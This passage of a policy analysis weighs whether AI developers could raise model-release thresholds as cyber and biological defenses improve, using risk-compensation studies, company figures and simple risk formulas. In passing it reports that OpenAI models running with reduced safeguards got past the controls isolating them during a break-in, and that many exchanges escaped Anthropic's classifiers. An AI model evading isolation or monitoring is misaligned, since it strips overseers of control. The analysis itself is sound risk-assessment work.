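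Its figures for open-source software show the difference. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real flaws and 62% as serious ones. If the same share of the rest were serious, Mythos Preview had found almost 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

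Maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, or about 2% of those the model had probably found. Anthropic gave reasons to expect a better result later. Maintainers normally have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and many were still early in that period. Some also repair flaws without announcing it, so the count may be too low. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

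Anthropic put the average time to repair a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only the flaws that maintainers had already repaired, it leaves out the slow cases and is too low. People also have to install the new version before the repair protects them.

Organizations that control their own software can act faster. Business customers used another Anthropic model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had fixed in an earlier version with an older model. When Brockman asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour. OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to a similar effort on its own systems, but it cautions that nobody has independently verified every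 repair it has recorded as complete.

These results are good evidence that some software became safer in 2026. They don't show that defenders gained on attackers, because attackers were getting faster too. Anthropic warned that models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws, but it gave no figure for how soon attacks now follow the publication of a flaw. If attackers need 30 days to exploit a published flaw, a hospital that installs updates in 20 is safe. If attackers come to need only 3 days and the hospital speeds up to 10, it is exposed for a week, even though it installs updates twice as fast as before. Epoch AI also expected that defenders would have to repair flaws much faster if such abilities became widely available.

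### Small organizations

By June, Glasswing had about 200 partners, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The partner count understates the program's reach, because one partner's repairs can protect millions of people who use its software. For most of the organizations that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

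Still, a patch from Microsoft or Apple doesn't help a hospital that never installs it, or one with weak passwords. In the open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI asked governments and AI companies to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments tools, money and practical help. Separately, OpenAI invites local governments, community banks and nonprofits to register for support, but a small hospital with no security staff may not know that it should register.

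Many small organizations couldn't run these models themselves. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes a plan to reach them through security companies that already serve many clients. This could protect thousands of hospitals and schools that would never apply for access on their own. But those companies often control their clients' computers remotely, so an attacker who took over one company could reach many clients at once. As with levees, the protection could reduce the usual losses but make the worst one larger.

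The letter also proposes measuring progress by how many organizations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether repairs work. A developer that wanted to raise a threshold would learn more from these figures than from the number of flaws found. In the hospital example, the developer would need to know what share of hospitals had installed the updates and how often attackers still got into the rest.

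### Whether protection makes organizations careless

If better protection made hospitals careless, some of its benefit would disappear before any developer raised a threshold. An administrator who thinks AI has fixed the hospital's software might stop training staff to recognize phishing emails. Anthropic's figures on flaws and repairs can't show whether anything like this happened, because they don't cover what its partners did about passwords, staff training or backups.

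The road and medical studies suggest that whether better defenses make people careless would depend on what people notice. Hardly anyone thinks about a software update after it installs itself overnight, so it is a bit like a vaccine against a cancer that might develop years later. A security product that reports every morning how many attacks it has stopped is more like better brakes. We would expect the security product to make people more careless, but that is a guess based on other fields.

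Insurance is a clearer case for concern, since it reduces what a firm loses in an attack without making the attack less likely. Suppose a break-in would cost a hospital $2 million, and a $40,000 security program would cut the yearly chance of one from 5% to 2%. The program reduces the expected loss by $60,000, so the hospital should buy it. If an insurer covers 80% of the loss, the hospital saves only $12,000 and has no financial reason to pay for the program. But the insurer would save $48,000, so it could make the program a condition of the policy or reduce the hospital's premium by, say, $30,000. Insurance could therefore make firms more or less careful, depending on whether insurers check their customers' security.

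In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards because testers wanted to measure the models' full abilities. That was a good reason, though the break-in can still look like carelessness. OpenAI relied on other controls to isolate the models, and the models got past them. Brockman says OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do. By that account, OpenAI misjudged the danger rather than deciding to take more risk because it was better protected.

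OpenAI became more careful afterward. It expanded its monitoring to cover more of its research, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself. Like Swedish drivers after the country switched to driving on the right, an AI company might relax again after a year without a serious incident, especially if its monitoring uses a lot of computing power.

### Attackers who change targets

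Attackers can also offset part of a protection's benefit, even if the people it protects stay as careful as before. A criminal who can't break into one hospital may try another, or use a different AI model. The effect on total harm is similar to that of risk compensation, but the mechanism is different because attackers aren't responding to their own safety.

Suppose half of all hospitals install the updates, which reduce the old model's success rate there from 10% to 5%. The stronger model the developer could release would succeed in 8% of attempts on updated hospitals and 16% on the others. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a year in every case.

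| | Attempts on hospitals that update | Attempts on the others | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Updates, same targets | 500 | 500 | 75 |
| Updates, some attackers switch | 200 | 800 | 90 |
| Updates, all attackers switch | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stronger model, same targets | 500 | 500 | 120 |
| Stronger model, all attackers switch | 0 | 1,000 | 160 |

If all the attackers switch, the updates don't reduce the total number of break-ins, even though no hospital has become careless and the developer has released nothing new. The stronger model leads to more break-ins whether or not attackers switch, because half the hospitals have no protection against it. In the last row, a developer that looked only at the updated hospitals would see no break-ins.

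The remedy also differs from the one for carelessness. Reminding staff at the updated hospitals to stay careful wouldn't help the hospitals without the updates, but updating every hospital would leave attackers no easier hospital to switch to. They might then turn to schools or water utilities, or to methods the updates don't address.

Model safeguards have the same weakness. Anthropic expected people who could profit from cyberattacks to try hard to get around Fable's filter, and an attacker who fails can try an open-weight model with no filter. If that model is less capable than Fable, the filter still prevents some harm. As open-weight models improve, the filter will prevent less harm, however well it works on Fable.

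### A hypothetical weakness in cryptography

The case for tying a release to outside defenses would be stronger if a model found a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and records secret. Suppose an unreleased model finds one in an algorithm that banks and hospitals use. The developer tells the government, withholds the method, and urges everyone to switch to a newer standard without the weakness.

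The most important protection would then be outside the model. No filter can repair a weak algorithm, so banks, hospitals and governments would have to replace it, and keeping the method secret would give them more time. Once they had all done so, publishing the method would do much less harm. A developer that waited until then would come closer to raising its threshold as defenses improve than Anthropic or OpenAI did with Fable 5 and Astra, although it would be withholding a method of attack, not setting a rule for a class of models.

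Secrecy would work only until someone else made the same discovery. A new encryption standard also couldn't protect data an attacker had already copied. An attacker who copies a hospital's encrypted records today might be able to read them in five years if he has learned the method by then, even if the hospital replaces its cryptography next month.

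## Biological defenses and what a higher threshold would rest on

A developer could test the case for a higher biological threshold against a standard in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. If a model can significantly help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", whether by using the developer's products or by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and expects to meet the standard itself, but doesn't guarantee it.

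Anthropic thinks the argument will probably require the developer to limit the model's behavior or detect misuse quickly, provide evidence that users can't easily get around these protections, and take precautions against theft. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on its model safeguards to argue that it met the standard. Defenses outside the model could also support the argument, but only if they make a catastrophe less likely.

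### Which defenses fit the wording

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and refuse suspicious ones. Screening lowers the chance of a catastrophe because an attack stopped this way harms nobody. A drug that halves a pandemic's death rate saves lives but doesn't lower that chance. If an attacker starts a pandemic that would have killed 30 million people without the drug, 15 million still die, which is also a catastrophe.

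In theory, a defense could save so many people that the harm would no longer be catastrophic. Anthropic doesn't say how many deaths count as catastrophic. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths. To reduce 30 million deaths to 3,000, defenses would have to prevent 99.99% of them. Health workers might do this by stopping an outbreak while it is still small, but not by treating the sick after it has spread around the world.

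Even screening could justify a higher threshold only if "significantly more likely" refers to the number of additional successful attacks, rather than the ratio of success rates with and without the model. Anthropic doesn't specify which it means. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 would succeed without AI, and four in 10,000 with a new model. If screening stops nine out of ten attacks that would have succeeded, the rates fall to 0.1 and 0.4 per 10,000. The model then adds 0.3 successes per 10,000 attempts instead of 3, but it still makes each attempt four times as likely to succeed.

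### What is in place

Biological defenses can change the chance that an attempt succeeds, how soon someone notices an outbreak, how far it spreads, or how many people die.

DNA screening mainly affects an attacker's chance of success. DNA sellers compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and can verify the customer's identity. A new American policy covers federally funded science, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that Congress could cover everyone else and that draft legislation already exists. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center also notes that screening doesn't bind the whole private market.

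Gaps in screening matter a great deal because attackers can look for them. Suppose screening catches 95% of the dangerous orders it checks but covers only 60% of the market. It would stop 57% of attackers who chose a seller at random, and hardly any who knew which sellers to avoid.

The best current indicator of how soon an outbreak would be noticed is the Belfer Center's judgment that detection in the United States "remains too reactive". Speed matters because outbreaks grow fast. If cases double every four days, noticing an outbreak 12 days sooner means that only an eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. A developer relying on faster detection would need to know how many days usually pass between the first infection and the outbreak's detection.

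Respirators, cleaner indoor air and infection control limit how far a disease spreads. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists all three among the measures AI may help people develop and deploy, but gives no figures for how many hospitals or schools have them. COVID-19, the last full test of the world's defenses, reached almost every country.

Vaccines and drugs reduce deaths, but the tool OpenAI has in use here is for research. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, and in May it announced a program to help trusted developers use it for biodefense. A tool that helps scientists find a drug doesn't save anyone until they have tested the drug, a factory has made it, and clinics have it in stock.

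### OpenAI's biodefense plan

*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, published in June 2026, is OpenAI's plan for using AI against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. OpenAI will give approved defenders access to its advanced models, speed up research on vaccines and other countermeasures, support early-warning systems, help experts prepare for and respond to outbreaks, and measure how AI affects risk and resilience.

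OpenAI expects biological capabilities to keep spreading, and it wants trusted partners to build strong defenses before less responsible people can use similar models for harm. It writes that societies will need to become more resilient faster than AI increases the risk. OpenAI does not offer anywhere in the plan to loosen a release limit when defenses improve. Someone might argue that release thresholds could rise if resilience did grow faster than the risk, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument.

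OpenAI writes that testing what models can do, checking safeguards and working with experts build the confidence needed to deploy advanced biological AI. These steps assess whether the model and its users are safe enough, not whether the world has become better protected. OpenAI similarly bases access to stronger tools on a user's mission, expertise and security, and can narrow or withdraw that access.

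OpenAI's promise to measure resilience would be the most useful part of its plan for a developer that wanted to link a release threshold to resilience. OpenAI wants measurements that can distinguish "promising demonstrations from validated progress", and it plans to test tools in exercises with clear measures of whether readiness improves. But the plan sets no targets or dates, so nobody could use it to decide when defenses had improved enough for a particular release.

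Anthropic has made a smaller commitment of this type for models that could replace the specialists needed to develop new weapons. It plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to them early. These steps would add to safeguards at least as strong as those it uses for known weapons.

In August 2026 Anthropic loosened its restrictions on biology, but not because outside defenses had improved. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. If the filter really became more precise, Anthropic could help more biologists without giving attackers more help, even if the world was no better prepared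 for an outbreak.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* soon after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that the model significantly helped people with basic training make weapons. He thinks that releasing open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than offering such models only behind strong safeguards. He calls this judgment quite uncertain, though he believes it is similar to the estimates of experts in the field.

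Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million, and thinks the models would add somewhat more than 0.1% to the yearly chance of such a pandemic. At exactly 0.1%, that would be 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance must be about 0.33%, or one extra pandemic every 300 years, unless some of the pandemics are much worse than COVID-19. The table uses 0.33% and shows the risk that would remain with better defenses.

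| | Added yearly chance of a pandemic | Deaths in one pandemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better defenses | 0.33% | 30 million | 100,000 |
| Deaths per attack fall by 50% | 0.33% | 15 million | 50,000 |
| Deaths per attack fall by 90% | 0.33% | 3 million | 10,000 |
| Successful attacks fall by 90% | 0.033% | 30 million | 10,000 |

The last two rows have the same expected deaths, but a catastrophe becomes less likely only in the last row. A developer following Anthropic's wording could cite defenses that stop attacks, but not vaccines that save just as many lives on average. A limit on expected deaths would count both, but a pandemic that killed 3 million people would still be a disaster, however low the yearly average.

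A higher threshold could also offset these gains. Suppose a developer responds to the better defenses by releasing a stronger open-weight model that triples the added chance of a pandemic to 1% a year. If the defenses have cut deaths per attack by 50%, the expected toll is 150,000 deaths a year, more than before they improved. If they have cut deaths per attack by 90%, it is 30,000.

Greenblatt thinks much better DNA screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs make known weapons. He doesn't expect it to do the same once models can substantially help with research on new ones. So the defense that offers the best reason to raise the threshold might stop working at the new threshold.

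### Weighing those deaths against other effects

Greenblatt thinks releasing these models would probably do more good than harm, because it would reduce the danger from much more powerful AI later. He values a life at $1 million to $10 million, which includes some of the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so he puts the yearly cost of release at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large.

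Greenblatt puts the chance that AI takes control away from people at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed by AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%. Open weights let researchers outside AI companies retrain a model and study its internal workings, which could help them make later systems safer. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt accepts that they could also help people build more powerful AI sooner, which he thinks is probably bad.

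His conclusion depends largely on how big he thinks the later danger is. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If open-weight models killed 100,000 people a year for five years, they would only have to reduce the later toll by 0.03% to save as many people as they killed. If the later toll were a hundred times smaller, they would have to reduce it by 3%, which is a lot to expect from research on open-weight models.

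One commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with smaller ones, so developers could keep most of the research benefit by releasing the smaller models, which become dangerous later. Another commenter pointed out that terrorists rarely try to do as much damage as they can. Greenblatt replied that his estimate already allowed for this, and that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to account for such a low probability.

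Greenblatt doesn't campaign for open-weight releases either, because they would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thinks they will probably be harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. He also says the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. Such access would allow much of the same research without giving attackers the model.

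In the meantime, he wants companies that release such models to filter dangerous virology out of the training data. He guesses that this could cut the risk to a half or a third, although someone could later train the model on the missing material. By his estimate, filtering could save about as many lives as halving the deaths per attack, and a developer could do it before release without waiting for hospitals or governments.

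### Why biology differs from software

In its February report, Anthropic prioritized biological weapons partly because robust defenses against them are harder to build than defenses against cyberattacks. It was even more pessimistic about new weapons, finding it "hard to envision" how AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh AI-assisted risks. OpenAI is more hopeful, but acknowledges that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and clinics.

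A software fix can reach users within days. An AI might find a promising vaccine just as quickly, but researchers would still have to test it on people, and manufacturers would need factories and supplies. Testing and production can take years, while AI developers release stronger models every few months. A developer that raises its threshold when a vaccine program begins may therefore expose people to several new generations of models before the vaccine is available.

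Biological attacks are also slow to prepare, which helps defenders. Anthropic expects that an amateur would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. Each question gives the company another chance to block him if he uses its service. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't get these chances once he has downloaded it, because it never sees his questions.

Monitoring can fail, though. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an account of the company's August report, writes that for almost a year, 133 million exchanges did not pass through the biological classifiers. They involved about 50,000 people working for companies that supply human feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's main concern was that there might be similar mistakes it had not found. Outside defenses would also protect against such lapses, but a developer that had raised its threshold because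 of those defenses would already be relying on them.

Protection also varies from country to country. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts to regulate DNA screening in the United States, Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks the American market is large enough that screening requirements for selling there could lead foreign companies to screen even without an international treaty. But American law has limited reach abroad, and gridlock in Congress could delay the requirements.

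An average for the best-prepared countries would badly overstate how safe everyone else is. Suppose vaccines and good hospitals would prevent 90% of deaths in countries with a sixth of the world's population and make no difference elsewhere. If the disease would otherwise kill the same share of people everywhere, total deaths would fall by only 15%. Greenblatt's estimate would drop from 100,000 a year to 85,000, and almost all the remaining deaths would be in the countries that the defenses didn't help.

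The lack of real attacks makes it hard to know whether any of these defenses work. Anthropic notes that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons and have caused limited casualties when they did. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that known cases of people misusing AI for biology have also come mostly from research. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) changed that somewhat by describing misuse of its models, including in biology, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But because Anthropic stopped these users itself, the cases are poor evidence of whether a DNA seller or a public health agency would have stopped them.

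In a controlled trial, Anthropic gave volunteers two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Volunteers with only the internet scored an average of 25%, while those with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Every participant still made critical mistakes. Anthropic's cutoff for stricter protections was 2.8 times the internet-only score, but it applied them anyway because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

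Better screening or vaccines wouldn't change these scores, just as software updates wouldn't change a model's score on the old hospital replica. A developer could raise the cutoff to 3.5 after defenses improved, but it would have no data for working out how much to raise the cutoff for a given improvement in screening. Anthropic finds it hard to estimate from test results how much a model would help an attacker in a real project lasting months.

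Estimates of the overall danger are too rough to fill this gap. Mowshowitz reports that, for new weapons, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group or government tries to develop one at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5 to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates he reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would be consistent with about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low.

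The highest of these overall estimates is 400 times the lowest. A defense that removed 90% of the danger would lower the range to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500, so the ranges with and without the defense would still overlap a great deal. A developer could not tell from estimates this uncertain whether the defense had worked, let alone how far to raise its threshold.

Better measurements are possible for some defenses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is developing benchmarks for DNA screening, which Hopkins recommends building on. They could show how reliably sellers catch dangerous orders, but not how many attackers would find a seller that doesn't screen. Natural outbreaks can show how quickly doctors notice a disease, how far it spreads and how many patients survive. This evidence is useful for a limit on expected deaths, but it reveals little about whether a model's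 help makes someone more likely to start an outbreak, which is the test in Anthropic's wording.

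## What the cases show about net risk and how a threshold could rise

Nobody has measured how attackers, hospitals and AI companies would react to higher release thresholds, so any estimate has to start from how people reacted to other kinds of protection. Their reactions ranged from no change that researchers could detect to riskier behavior that cancelled the protection's entire benefit.

| Case | Whom it protects | Who changes behavior | What they gain | Who bears the harm | Measured offset | Can they undo it? |
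|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American car safety rules | People in cars | Drivers | Speed | People in cars and pedestrians | Full in Peltzman's study, much smaller in most later ones | Yes, on the next trip |
| Seat belt laws | People in cars | Drivers | Speed | Everyone on the road | Between 10% and −20%, by Evans's estimate | Yes, on the next trip |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | Everyone on the road | Taxi drivers | Time, and so more fares | Everyone on the road | Full by number of accidents, partial by harm | Yes, on the next trip |
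| Head restraints in stock cars | Racing drivers | Racing drivers | A better chance of winning | Drivers, pit crews and spectators | Small for serious injuries to drivers | Yes, in the next race |
| HIV prevention pills | People who take them | The same people | Sex without condoms | The same people and their partners | No sign of any for HIV, unclear for other infections | Partly |
| HPV vaccination | Vaccinated people | Probably nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None detected | Nothing to undo |
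| Naloxone | People who use opioids | The same people, if anyone | Drug use at lower risk | The same people and victims of theft | Disputed, from none to full | Partly |
| Levees | People on flood plains | Builders, buyers and local governments | Usable land and tax revenue | Residents, taxpayers and towns downstream | Often large, but with no reliable general figure | Rarely |
| Higher threshold for a model on a company's servers | Hospitals and patients | Developers and attackers | Sales for developers, better tools for attackers | Hospitals and patients | Unknown | Mostly |
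| Higher threshold for an open-weight model | Hospitals and patients | Developers and attackers | Wider use for developers, better tools for attackers | Hospitals and patients | Unknown | No |

People changed their behavior most when they gained a lot from taking extra risk and could feel the protection, as the Munich taxi drivers could. Whether this canceled the benefit depended largely on how strong the protection was. Men on the HIV pill would have had to increase their exposure about a hundredfold to cancel its protection, whereas driving 11 to 18% more dangerously would have canceled the forecast benefit of anti-lock brakes.

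Behind levees, the people who profited often weren't the ones who would pay for a flood, and nobody could easily move the houses afterward.

Releasing a stronger AI model has most of the features associated with a large offset. The developer earns money from the model and follows news about defenses closely, while hospitals and patients bear most of the harm. Updates that halve the success rate of attacks are closer to brakes than to the HIV pill, and an open-weight release is even harder to undo than a suburb. One encouraging difference is that a developer makes only a few large decisions a year, which outsiders can check, whereas nobody could have supervised every taxi driver in Munich. The cases are a reason to plan for a substantial offset, but they differ in too many ways at once to show how much each feature matters or how large the offset would be.

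### Intended spending and unintended compensation

If hospital updates cut break-ins from 100 a year to 50, and a developer then raises its threshold until break-ins return to 100, the developer has chosen to trade the safety gain for a more useful model. The planners in New Orleans did much the same when they counted new suburbs among the benefits of the levees.

Risk compensation adds to this. Attackers who fail may try more often, and hospital managers may cancel phishing training. Users may give a model passwords they would once have withheld, and a city council may cut the security budget after a year with few break-ins. None of these people decides how much total risk to accept, and no company's policy limits what they do.

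Whether unchanged risk counts as a failure therefore depends on the rule's purpose. Car safety rules were meant to save lives, so when Peltzman concluded that road deaths had not fallen, he was describing a failure. If a rule is meant to let developers release stronger models at constant risk, unchanged risk means that it has worked.

Holding break-ins at the previous year's level of 100 doesn't make the higher threshold a good rule, because hospitals would have had only 50 without it. At $2 million each, the 50 additional break-ins cost $100 million a year, so raising the threshold is worthwhile only if the stronger model's benefits exceed that amount. A comparison with the previous year would not show this cost.

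Anthropic promises to explain in its risk reports whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. A developer that raises a threshold could do the same for the risk it adds compared with leaving the threshold unchanged. But the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed, such as patients whose records are stolen, so the decision could still be unfair even if the benefits outweigh the risks.

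Even if loosening a safeguard only returns risk to its earlier level, it can also leave people more dependent on a single defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how technical, organizational and societal measures can work together, as vaccines, masks and hand-washing do against disease, although none is fully effective alone. Suppose a developer's filter stops 90 of every 100 attacks, and hospital updates stop half of the rest. Five attacks succeed, compared with ten before the updates. If the developer loosens its filter to stop only 80, ten succeed again. But if attackers then find a way around the updates, 20 succeed, twice as many as with the old filter. By loosening its filter because hospitals have improved their defenses, the developer partly replaces its own safeguards with theirs, whereas *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with open-weight models,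 argues that preparing society should "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern advanced AI.

### How much room a defense leaves

A short formula separates the two effects. Let d be the share of expected harm that a defense would remove if nobody changed their behavior, and b the offset. Each unit of exposure then causes 1 − (1 − b)d times as much harm as before. The break-even point, m, is how many times larger exposure can become before risk returns to its old level:

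m = 1/(1 − (1 − b)d)

If updates halve the harm per unit and nobody changes their behavior, exposure can double without raising total risk (m = 2). If behavior offsets 20% of the protection, each unit causes 60% as much harm as before. Doubling exposure then raises total risk by 20%, while increasing exposure by 50% lowers it by 10%. The table shows total risk as a percentage of its old level for a defense that would halve the harm per unit if behavior stayed the same.

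| Offset | Same exposure | Exposure up by half | Exposure doubled | Break-even exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 2.5 times |
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 2 times |
| 20% | 60% | 90% | 120% | 1.67 times |
| 50% | 75% | 113% | 150% | 1.33 times |
| 100% | 100% | 150% | 200% | No increase |

With Evans's range for seat belts, exposure could grow to between 1.8 and 2.5 times its old level. With the 74% offset he measured when drivers crossed in front of an oncoming car, it could grow to only 1.15 times that level.

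But a developer shouldn't apply a percentage like this directly to another field, because its meaning depends on how strong the protection is. A 20% offset means that attackers try 20% more often if the defense halves harm, but almost three times as often if it removes 90% of harm. If attackers make only 20% more attempts against the stronger defense, exposure can grow more than eightfold, while the formula with a 20% offset would limit that growth to about 3.6 times. It is better to estimate how people's behavior will change and calculate the offset from that.

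A strong defense allows a large increase in exposure, but overestimating it can also raise risk sharply. A developer that believes a defense removes 90% of harm could let exposure grow tenfold without expecting total risk to rise. If the defense really removes 80%, total risk doubles. The same ten-point error matters less for a weaker defense. If the developer believes a defense removes 50% of harm and lets exposure double, but the defense really removes 40%, risk rises by only 20%.

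The formula also uses average harm, which is a poor guide to the worst attacks. Koessler and colleagues find that when regulators limit deaths, they usually set several limits, each for how often accidents that kill a given number of people may happen. An AI developer could apply the formula separately to attacks of different sizes and use the lowest result. If hospital updates halve ordinary break-ins but prevent only 10% of attacks that would shut down every hospital at once, exposure could grow by about 11%, rather than the 100% that ordinary break-ins alone would allow.

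As in the earlier hospital calculation, the rise in the threshold on a capability test may have to be much smaller than m, because a better model can attract more attackers and help them get past more of the updates.

### When several developers use the same room

Suppose three developers each contribute one unit of exposure, and better defenses halve the harm per unit. Total exposure could then grow from three units to six without raising the risk. But if each developer sees room for three more units and uses all of it, each contributes four and the total is twelve. At half the harm per unit, twelve units do as much damage as six did before, so total risk doubles. With a 20% offset, it would be 2.4 times its old level.

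Each of the three developers used the same improvement in defenses to justify its own release, though none overestimated that improvement. The sum assumes that each developer's models lead to additional attacks. If attackers only switch between three similar models, exposure rises by less, and each developer could make that argument for its own release.

A single developer can make a similar mistake over time if it compares each new model only with its last one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases even when each release looks acceptable. Five releases that each raise risk by 10% raise it by 61% in total.

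### Counting only defenses in use

The framework by Tse and colleagues, a joint work of the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, allows a threshold to change with society's defenses. A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the model's capabilities, its potential users and the conditions of its use exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model could be too dangerous in one year and acceptable in another. Tse and colleagues also suggest that thresholds for open models might rise over time as the community finds and deals with threats. But their framework relies on an overall judgment of these factors, with no test for each, so a developer that wants to release a model has plenty of freedom to conclude that society is ready.

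A stricter rule would count a defense only after people have installed it and testers have tried to defeat it with the model the developer wants to release. This guards against counting defenses that have only been announced. As of May 2026, maintainers of open-source software had repaired only about 2% of the serious flaws Mythos Preview had probably found.

Security updates can do little to reduce break-ins when only some hospitals install them. If 60% of hospitals have updates that halve the success rate of attacks, and attackers choose targets at random, break-ins fall by 30%. Exposure can then grow by a factor of 1.43 before break-ins return to their original level. If attackers can tell which hospitals lack the updates, break-ins may not fall at all.

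The rule's drawbacks are delay and the difficulty of collecting figures from thousands of hospitals that have no duty to provide them. A few hospitals that never install anything could also keep the threshold low for everyone. One answer is a separate, stricter limit for the least protected. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places with especially vulnerable people, such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

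The nearest precedent in AI policy is Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company must describe which of its own safeguards were in place on a particular date and how well they work. A report on outside defenses could do the same, although Anthropic would have to rely on other people's records.

### Spending part of the gain

After updates that should halve the harm, a developer could let exposure grow by half instead of doubling it. Risk then stays below its old level as long as the offset is less than a third. If the developer lets exposure grow by only a quarter, it can tolerate an offset of up to 60%. This margin protects against errors that tests don't reveal, such as an unexpected reaction. But people go without some of the stronger model's benefits, even if the defenses work as well as hoped.

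Some regulators, such as British nuclear regulators, set two risk limits and require anyone between them to keep reducing the risk, which already stops operators from taking all the risk the upper limit allows. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find this rule vague and think it encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. The rule also doesn't help an AI developer decide whether to offset a quarter of a safety gain or three-quarters with riskier releases.

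An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in testing, to keep models from reaching a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing models was not mature enough to determine exactly how large the buffer should be. Nobody could justify an exact share of a safety gain either, but a developer could still choose a round number, such as half, and publish it. An arbitrary share fixed in advance is harder to manipulate than a new judgment before every release.

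### Waiting before a rise

Because people take time to react to better protection, a developer that waits before raising its threshold can see whether attackers have moved to other targets or hospitals have stopped training their staff. But a cut in a security budget may not appear until the next financial year, and some of the building behind levees took decades, so a developer that waited six weeks would see only the fastest reactions.

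Waiting also gives defenders time to use a model before the public gets it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models such a head start. It works only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find an equally useful substitute, and before the public release. If defenders do this at an average rate of μ per year, and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, the chance that a head start of τ years succeeds is

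μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's main example, defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. A head start of six months works 60% of the time, and one of a year works 70%. No head start, however long, works more than 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes finish first. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, a year's head start works only 11% of the time, and extending it barely helps. So a developer can tell little from the length of a wait about whether it has achieved anything, and would learn more by checking how many of the chosen defenders have finished.

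The wait has a downside for everyone who isn't among the chosen defenders. Under Commey's assumed rates, well-equipped attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year even if the developer releases nothing, compared with 50% for ordinary defenders. A release would therefore help ordinary defenders more than it would help those attackers, but it would help unskilled attackers most, since they have hardly any other way to get such a model. The best policy in Commey's calculations depends on these rates. Immediate open-weight release with safeguards is best in 44% of the combinations tested, and a head start for defenders is best in 31%.

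Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks restrictions make people much less safe. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before they release it. Skilled attackers can already break into any organization they choose, so a stronger model would help them little. But it would let unskilled attackers break into targets like a small hospital with two-year-old software. Saxe wants companies to make such models widely available on their own servers, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. That would stop some unskilled attackers if the monitoring works.

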